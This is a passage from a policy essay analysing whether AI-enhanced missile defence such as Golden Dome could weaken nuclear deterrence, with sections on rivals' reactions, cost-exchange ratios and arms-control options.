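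Planners have good reason to guess high when they estimate a rival's defences. Overestimating them wastes money and may provoke an arms race, but underestimating them could mean losing the deterrent. Planners also have to guess a long way ahead. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The three, who worked with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that AI will help other countries find ways to defeat the American deterrent faster than the United States can modify it. The fear therefore extends beyond states that are behind in AI.

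One possible remedy is to make AI development easier to verify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses assurances that a state's AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. But even if inspectors could confirm what software a state had trained, they would still have to work out how it affected the number of warheads that would get through the state's defences. That number depends on secret sensors and on decoys that the defender may never have seen.

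AI-enhanced defences can also seem better than they are. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought automation was more likely to appear to improve counterforce than to actually improve it. Horowitz (2026) describes a common pattern in which people trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it correctly. He is writing about how militaries view their own systems, but if rivals go through the same stages, they would fear AI-enhanced defences most while those defences were still poor, and might later overlook real improvements.

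There is some evidence that rivals react to defences of doubtful quality. In their reply to Lantis and colleagues, Lieber and Press report that two senior Russian officials had cited American missile defences as proof that the United States intended to neutralise Russia's nuclear forces. Lieber and Press described the American system at the time as a prototype. But officials may exaggerate their fears to win bigger budgets or diplomatic concessions, so such statements are weak evidence of what they believe.

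Other evidence points the opposite way. The *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that leaders in Moscow and Beijing generally think the strategic balance is moving in their favour because they have modernised their forces to assure retaliation as American missile defence and precision strike improve. This is an outside assessment of those leaders' views, but if it is right, neither government is suffering a crisis of confidence now. The assessment fits a weaker version of link 2, in which governments worry about losing the ability to retaliate and act before they lose it.

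### Whether an attacker could be sure enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, mainly because an attacker has to succeed at everything at once. It must find the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, destroy them within minutes or hours, and intercept any surviving missiles that are launched. It cannot rehearse any of this against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it firmly enough to start a nuclear war.

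They expect AI to help missile defence somewhat, perhaps by making interceptors lighter and more agile. But a rival could spoil the training data by staging misleading missile tests. It could also attack from unexpected directions or strike the defence itself, and it would have years to prepare while the defence was being built. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop an underwater drone or a bomb smuggled into a port.

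Many of the other countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It needs only to create enough doubt, not to match the attacker's AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's similar argument that AI may help deception more than detection and so act as a "fog of war machine".

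This is a strong argument that a rational government would not attempt a disarming strike. It is a weaker argument against link 2, because the doubt that restrains an attacker may not reassure its target. American planners may be unable to rule out that 20 Chinese warheads would arrive, while Chinese planners are unable to rule out that none would. Both can be right to worry, because both outcomes are possible.

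Winter-Levy more or less accepts this, and his argument that deterrence will survive also supports much of the SIPRI argument. He says the countermeasures he relies on are themselves a form of arms racing, and that some are dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a state that lets junior commanders launch because it fears losing contact with them makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

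Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to be cautious about using AI in their nuclear forces, and insecure ones, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. If he is right, a missile defence could also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous by leading the other side to hand more decisions to machines. He concedes that militaries have used AI in nuclear systems too little for anyone to test the prediction.

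### The case that advanced AI could undo deterrence

Some writers think the sceptics are extrapolating from AI that is too weak. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could build military hardware so cheaply that a disarming strike would become realistic. The country could watch the oceans with radar satellites, follow submarines with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles the strike missed. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, calls missile defence the part that "makes the whole scheme viable", because even a well-executed strike would probably miss something.

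The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further, claiming that superintelligent systems could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones (as summarised in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib, 2025). If that were possible, there would be little left to intercept, so missile defence would hardly matter.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI will undermine nuclear retaliation. They note that nuclear weapons are primitive machines that nobody can hack over a network, and that physics limits how far the sound of a submarine carries through rough water. They add that a desperate weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no interceptor could stop, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter its enemy. They call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous.

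Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that AI might locate nuclear forces, and that even the impression that it can do so might undermine deterrence. But they doubt that a small lead would be enough, and think a large one would be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the leading models or sabotage the data centres.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether a country can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Horowitz admits that his doubts about tracking launchers and submarines assume that AI and related technologies will not advance faster than most experts expect. Expert forecasts have been unreliable. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, to wait about 45 years for an algorithm that could do mathematical research, yet AI systems are already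 proving new theorems. Unlike mathematical proofs, tens of thousands of interceptors would need factories and rockets, and rivals would see the launches. A sudden breakthrough is therefore more likely in finding rivals' weapons, or in the software of existing defences, than in a new shield.

### How few arriving warheads would still deter

In the exchange with Lieber and Press, Tom Sauer argues that one accurate, invulnerable nuclear weapon is enough to deter an attack. He can hardly imagine a dispute for which the United States would accept the certain loss of a major city, so he concludes that Russia and China need not worry much about American primacy. Wirtz agrees that even a remote chance of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders.

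By Sauer's standard, the 5.4 warheads that arrive on average in the worked case are more than enough. If each warhead's fate is independent, the chance that none of the 40 arrives is about 0.3%. But if only 20 warheads survive the first strike and 1.2 arrive on average, that chance rises to about 30%. Sauer's standard requires one invulnerable weapon, and counterforce and defence together make it hard for a state to know that it has one.

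Advocates of damage limitation, as Winter-Levy explains their view, see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20, and think a government that expected to lose two might be readier to escalate in a crisis. Damage limitation has long been American policy, though most academic strategists oppose it. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) defends the opposing academic position that a state needs a survivable force able to inflict unacceptable damage and gains no security from having more than that.

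China is the best historical test because it went decades without an assured second strike. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in every case. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. On this evidence, a moderate improvement in American missile interception might not frighten Beijing.

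Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argues that China relies on leaving an attacker unsure of complete success, and that this uncertainty has to be large enough to deter, not merely above zero. In a related memo with the same title, Wu points to 1969, when the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China even though it could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon. The two superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it deployed a new intermediate-range missile, but China's own leaders did not feel confident until the mid-1980s.

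That gap of about ten years suggests that reassuring the state that would retaliate can take more than deterring the state that might attack. An average of 5.4 arriving warheads could deter an American president from striking first but still be too few to reassure a Chinese planner who suspects the number will be closer to one after the next software update.

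## How rivals respond, and who can afford to keep up

According to link 3 of the SIPRI argument, a government that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate will build more nuclear weapons, or different ones. Half a century of disputes over missile defence provides some evidence about this, though hardly any of it involves AI.

### The ABM Treaty and Russia's new weapons

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay almost undefended, so that neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defences. Each could initially protect two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In December 2001 the United States announced that it would withdraw, and went on to build GMD. Congress later ordered a study, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Defending the Homeland* (2020), of whether rivals' reactions had cancelled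 out the benefits.

Warhead totals alone don't support the idea that missile defences lead rivals to build up their offensive forces. The Soviet stockpile kept growing while the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. By 2018, long after the United States withdrew from the treaty, Russia had less than a fifth as many warheads as the Soviet Union had in 1985. The Cold War and its end evidently mattered far more than missile defence. The treaty may have prevented an even larger build-up, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

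Vladimir Putin's account of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty changed over time. In December 2001 he called it "erroneous" but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. In March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, he presented new weapons as Russia's answer to those defences and warned that inaction would lead to "the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential". The weapons included the Avangard glide vehicle, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone. At the time the United States had 44 interceptors against more than a thousand deployed Russian warheads.

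Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded that Russia had used American defences to justify a modernisation it would most likely have carried out anyway. Many of the missiles it deployed between about 2000 and the mid-2010s replaced ageing Soviet ones. Russian leaders also see nuclear weapons as essential to their country's status and want to sustain its arms industry. And Russia has its own missile defence, with 68 nuclear-armed interceptors. The laboratory works for the American government, which has an interest in playing down the side effects of its defences, but these explanations are plausible.

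Missile defence probably affected what kinds of weapons Russia built, and the weapons' designs are better evidence of this than the speeches. A country that only wanted to replace old missiles would have little use for a nuclear-powered drone that crosses an ocean underwater. The Livermore study accepts that Russian expectations about future American defences appear to have influenced the modernisation.

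There is less evidence that American missile defence affected how many strategic warheads Russia deployed. In 2020 Russia had 1,447 deployed and the United States had 1,457. But the New START treaty of 2010 limited both countries' deployed forces, so Russia could not openly have responded with a large increase.

That restriction ended when New START expired in February 2026. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, point out that Russia could now quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles. China and Russia blamed the treaty's lapse without a replacement on the "irresponsible policy" of the United States, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. The expiry makes it easier to test whether missile defence causes build-ups, because Russia is now free to add warheads if its planners think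 they need them.

### China's expansion

China never signed the ABM Treaty or New START, so no treaty stopped it from responding to missile defences by building more missiles. It had about 20 intercontinental missiles in 2002 and 100 in 2020. In 2019 the American intelligence chief testified that China's nuclear modernisation was meant to provide a second-strike capability and "a way to overcome missile defenses". This is an outsider's judgement, but an American official, unlike a Chinese one, had no obvious reason to blame American defences.

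Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory nevertheless treats missile defence as only one of many causes of China's missile build-up. The Pentagon reported in January 2001, before the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty, that China was already developing two new mobile intercontinental missiles and a new submarine-launched one. However, Congress had made national missile defence official policy in 1999, so China may have anticipated the withdrawal. China's conventional forces improved even more than its nuclear ones. Its military spending rose more than fourfold between 2002 and 2019, and its economy grew almost tenfold. Given this broader growth, the fivefold increase in its intercontinental missiles looks less like a specific reaction to GMD.

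The study also argues that China's build-up far exceeds what GMD could stop. This argument is less persuasive because it compares the interceptors with China's whole force instead of the part that would survive a first strike. If only a tenth of the 100 missiles survived, ten would face a defence with enough interceptors for about ten objects. A Chinese planner who feared a disarming strike could reasonably want many more missiles. The study also dates from before China's new silo fields became public in 2021, so it can't explain why China built them.

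### What Golden Dome is for

Until recently the United States could tell Russia and China that its homeland defence was not aimed at them. The Atlantic Council summarises the 2022 policy as staying ahead of North Korea's missiles while relying on deterrence against Russia and China. President Trump's January 2025 order abandoned that distinction by calling for a defence against missile attacks from any adversary, including peers, and for means of destroying missiles before launch.

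The programme's first steps are more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Guetlein said on 17 September that the programme would first prioritise defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and "decapitation" strikes, which are surprise attacks meant to kill or disable the leadership. The Pentagon plans to complete this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and a second stage, using newer technologies, by 2035.

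This may not reassure Moscow or Beijing much. A decapitation strike could involve only a few missiles, and so could retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. A defence that can stop one may be able to stop the other, whatever its owner intends.

Nobody outside the programme knows how large it will be. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO's design has 7,800 armed satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 of them over two decades. CBO expects that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would still overwhelm the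 system.

Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion over ten years. He told lawmakers that outsiders multiply the price of older systems, which "is not what Golden Dome is doing" (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). He also hopes AI and other technologies will reduce the cost of each kill (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). His estimate and CBO's $1.2 trillion over 20 years cover different periods and probably different systems. Much of the gap depends on space-based interceptors. Guetlein has said he won't produce boost-phase interceptors for space if they prove unaffordable, and without space-based interceptors CBO's figure falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

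Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits CBO's analysts in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) with admitting that they do not know what the programme will eventually cost. The Pentagon has refused to brief them. Russian and Chinese planners presumably know little more, and they have reason to prepare for the larger version.

### How Russia and China have reacted

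In May 2025 Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in their *JOINT STATEMENT by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also accused unnamed nuclear powers of planning to strike first and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". The accusation matches link 2 almost exactly, but the statement mentions AI only in a separate paragraph, about cooperation in talks on its military uses.

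The two governments repeated their objections in May 2026, days after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", as the South China Morning Post noted. In December, Trump said the United States was testing weapons in space, and his defence secretary announced a live-fire test of Golden Dome's control system. Russia's foreign ministry replied that American actions were bringing the world to a dangerous threshold, according to *美国已在太空测试武器”，俄方发出强烈警告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网.

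Governments have diplomatic reasons to make such complaints. In Naked Capitalism's *Golden Dome Dangers* (2025), a Harvard professor describes decades of dialogues with Russian and Chinese nuclear experts who expressed the same fears. Their concern is somewhat more telling than the official complaints, although they don't decide what their countries build.

Rivals' actions are also hard to interpret. Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, treat two Russian weapons demonstrations that autumn as an early sign of how rivals will respond. But Putin had already presented the weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon, in 2018, so Golden Dome can't have been the reason for developing them. China may be building space defences of its own. The head of American forces in the Pacific says China has used an orbiting weapon to intercept a missile launched from the ground,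 according to RT's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Such a weapon probably takes longer to develop than the two years since Trump's order.

### Whether a poor defence can still provoke a build-up

Lamb and Grego think Golden Dome will fail technically but start an arms race anyway. They argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now, so a programme with an extremely ambitious goal and a budget in the hundreds of billions will prompt them to add missiles and warheads. Rivals may also build weapons that go around the defence, such as glide vehicles and fractional orbital bombardment systems, which put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completes a full circuit. They may target the defence itself with cyberattacks or anti-satellite weapons.

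The Livermore study supports this reasoning, though it doubts some of the history. It notes that states design strategic missiles for the defences they expect to face, so what looks like an overreaction may be a hedge. CBO similarly judges that Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their current forces, but might still enlarge them to be sure of keeping that ability.

One good reply is that Moscow and Beijing were expanding their nuclear and missile forces for years before Golden Dome, as CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* points out. Another is that rivals need not spend money countering the defence if it is as poor as Lamb and Grego believe. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome*, which calls the programme a strategic blunder, says that Chinese and Russian planners "would be smart not to overreact" because no effective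 system is feasible soon.

Rivals could wait to respond only if they could still do so in time once the defence began to work. Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles fairly quickly, so it can wait longer than a country that would have to build new submarines. AI weakens the case for waiting, because a software update could improve a defence faster than any rival could add weapons.

### The case for defending the homeland

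Supporters of missile defence can accept that it provokes rivals and still think it worthwhile, because an interceptor might stop a missile launched by accident or without authority. Deterrence can't prevent such a launch because it works by influencing leaders who choose whether to attack.

A limited defence may also reduce coercion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argues that without GMD the United States would have been more exposed and had less room to negotiate in its crises with North Korea. Its allies would have worried more about whether it would risk its own cities for them. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that defences give leaders time and options in a crisis. They also complicate an attacker's plans. If nobody can predict which warheads will get through, an attacker can't count on a small strike to destroy a particular command post.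 CBO notes that this could encourage the attacker to launch a large strike instead.

The moral argument for missile defence is that even if governments have to live with mutual vulnerability, that isn't a reason to preserve it. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, told an interviewer that protecting citizens from emerging threats is the government's responsibility. Russia and China are both investing in missile defence, which suggests they see the same responsibility to their own citizens.

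These arguments are strongest for a defence that is visibly small. The Livermore study found that rivals' reactions had not undermined GMD's benefits, partly because the United States had needed almost two decades to field 44 interceptors and could not expand the system quickly. It warned that Russia and China would almost certainly be suspicious of a layered system that could grow more easily, and Golden Dome is meant to be such a system. Panda (2026), in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, suggests protecting selected areas instead, which he considers less destabilising and more affordable. If the areas were command posts and missile bases, most cities would stay vulnerable to rivals' retaliation.

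Even a small defence can provoke the state it is aimed at. GMD did not dissuade North Korea from developing intercontinental missiles, and American commanders warned in 2020 that the country's arsenal could challenge the system by 2025.

### What each side pays

A state can keep ahead of a defence as long as new weapons cost less than the means of stopping them. The cost-exchange ratio measures this as what the defender must spend to neutralise each dollar the attacker spends on additional weapons:

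Cost-exchange ratio = interceptors per extra missile × price of an interceptor ÷ price of a missile

In an illustration by Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. At that cost ratio of 10, the defender loses the arms race. If AI automated most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio would fall to 0.1 and building more interceptors would make sense.

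The illustration assumes one interceptor per missile. In the worked case from earlier, with ten decoys per warhead, the defence needed 3.9 interceptors per warhead at the lower false-alarm rate and 11.9 at the higher one, and some warheads still got through. Assuming one warhead per missile and ignoring the cost of the decoys, the ratios are:

| Case | Interceptors per missile | Interceptor price | Missile price | Ratio |
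|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting point | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| Pimpale's case with AI | 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Decoys, few false alarms | 3.9 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.39 |
| Decoys, many false alarms | 11.9 | $100,000 | $1 million | 1.19 |
| Decoys, few false alarms, cheaper missiles too | 3.9 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 3.9 |

If there are many false alarms, decoys cancel the whole advantage of a hundredfold price cut. The last row shows what happens if the attacker also uses AI to build missiles for a tenth of the price, whereas Pimpale assumes the attacker's costs stay the same because the attacker is behind in AI.

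A hundredfold cut in costs is also a lot to expect. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and overheads another 21–22%. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because the companies would still have to pay for production. Pimpale replies that parts can become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to work out their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. That makes a tenfold saving easier to believe, but even with few false alarms it would leave the ratio at 3.9.

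Interceptors in orbit do even worse, because most are out of range when a missile launches. The 7,800 satellites in CBO's design would cost about $172 billion to build, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles they could engage. Cutting costs a hundredfold would still leave $172 million per missile, which the defender would have to pay again every five years. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, which narrows the gap, but the attacker still seems to have the advantage.

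The defender does better if it strikes first. If only a tenth of a rival's missiles survive, the rival has to buy ten for every one it can fire back. This divides each ratio in the table by ten, though the defender also has to pay for the weapons used in the first strike. Missile defence that is uneconomic against a full attack could therefore be affordable against retaliation by the surviving missiles. A rival can reverse this by spending on hiding its missiles instead of buying more.

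### Time, and who falls behind

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could achieve a disarming capability in two to five years, but acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up development because engineers would still have to run experiments. Golden Dome's space-based interceptors are not due to begin flight tests until 2027.

The defender then has to deploy its design. The American air force secretary said in December that the United States had launched more than 200 satellites in three months, about half as many as in the previous ten years. If it launched 200 interceptors every three months and each lasted five years, it would never have more than about 4,000 in orbit. Pimpale's design needs around 100,000 in orbit, which would mean launching 20,000 a year. Cheap rockets may make that possible, but rivals would see the launches.

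How well rivals could respond depends on their AI, industrial capacity and existing arsenals. Pimpale thinks the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, much less time than it takes to deploy a defence, and China has more industrial capacity than the United States. Russia has no comparable AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to depend on open models several years behind the best. But it already has a large arsenal and can add warheads to its missiles. North Korea has neither China's AI and industry nor Russia's arsenal, so it would probably find an AI-enhanced defence hardest to match.

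A state that can't afford to keep up might try to slow its rival down instead. Pimpale lists disrupting supply chains, poisoning training data and sabotaging training runs, and warns that attacks on data centres would probably start a war. An arms race over missile defence could therefore lead to attacks on civilian AI companies.

### Limits on interceptors, sensors and software

Rivals could also agree on limits. Pimpale suggests capping satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would sign, since only the country behind would gain. That may be too pessimistic, because the leader would also have something to gain if it expected its rivals to build more warheads or sabotage its data centres, or if it faced a bill of $1.2 trillion. Chatham House's *Trump's Golden Dome plan threatens to fuel a new arms race*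 (2025) recommends using Golden Dome as leverage to restart arms control, which would work only if the United States were willing to give up part of the system.

Voluntary restraint has a poor record. The United States cancelled several laser weapons that might have made its defences more capable, and offered Russia technical exchanges and transparency measures. Russia still wanted legally binding limits on the number, quality and location of defences.

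The prospects for a treaty are poor at present. In September 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no dialogue with Washington on strategic stability (Говорит Москва, *Рябков сообщил о готовности России к диалогу с США по стратегической стабильности*). Russia also supports China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks. Some arrangements on missile launches and large exercises survive, Ryabkov said in June (Куницына, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*).

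Interceptors would be the easiest to limit because satellites can photograph silos and other countries can track objects in orbit. A state might still disguise armed satellites, and Pimpale gives the example of weapons hidden in what looks like an orbiting data centre. Sensors are harder to restrict because the satellites that guide interceptors also warn of attack, and a country with worse warning might be more likely to launch by mistake.

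Software is even harder to verify. Inspectors could ask to examine the program that distinguishes warheads from decoys, but a government that let them would show its rivals which decoys work. It also could not prove that it would run the same version in a war, because an operator can replace software within hours.

A limit on interceptors would still constrain an AI-enhanced defence, because 100 interceptors can't destroy more than 100 warheads, however good the AI is, unless some of them carry several kill vehicles. The United States has researched interceptors of that kind, and a treaty would have to count their kill vehicles too. The limit would also have to be low compared with the number of warheads each side expects to survive a first strike, rather than the number it owns.
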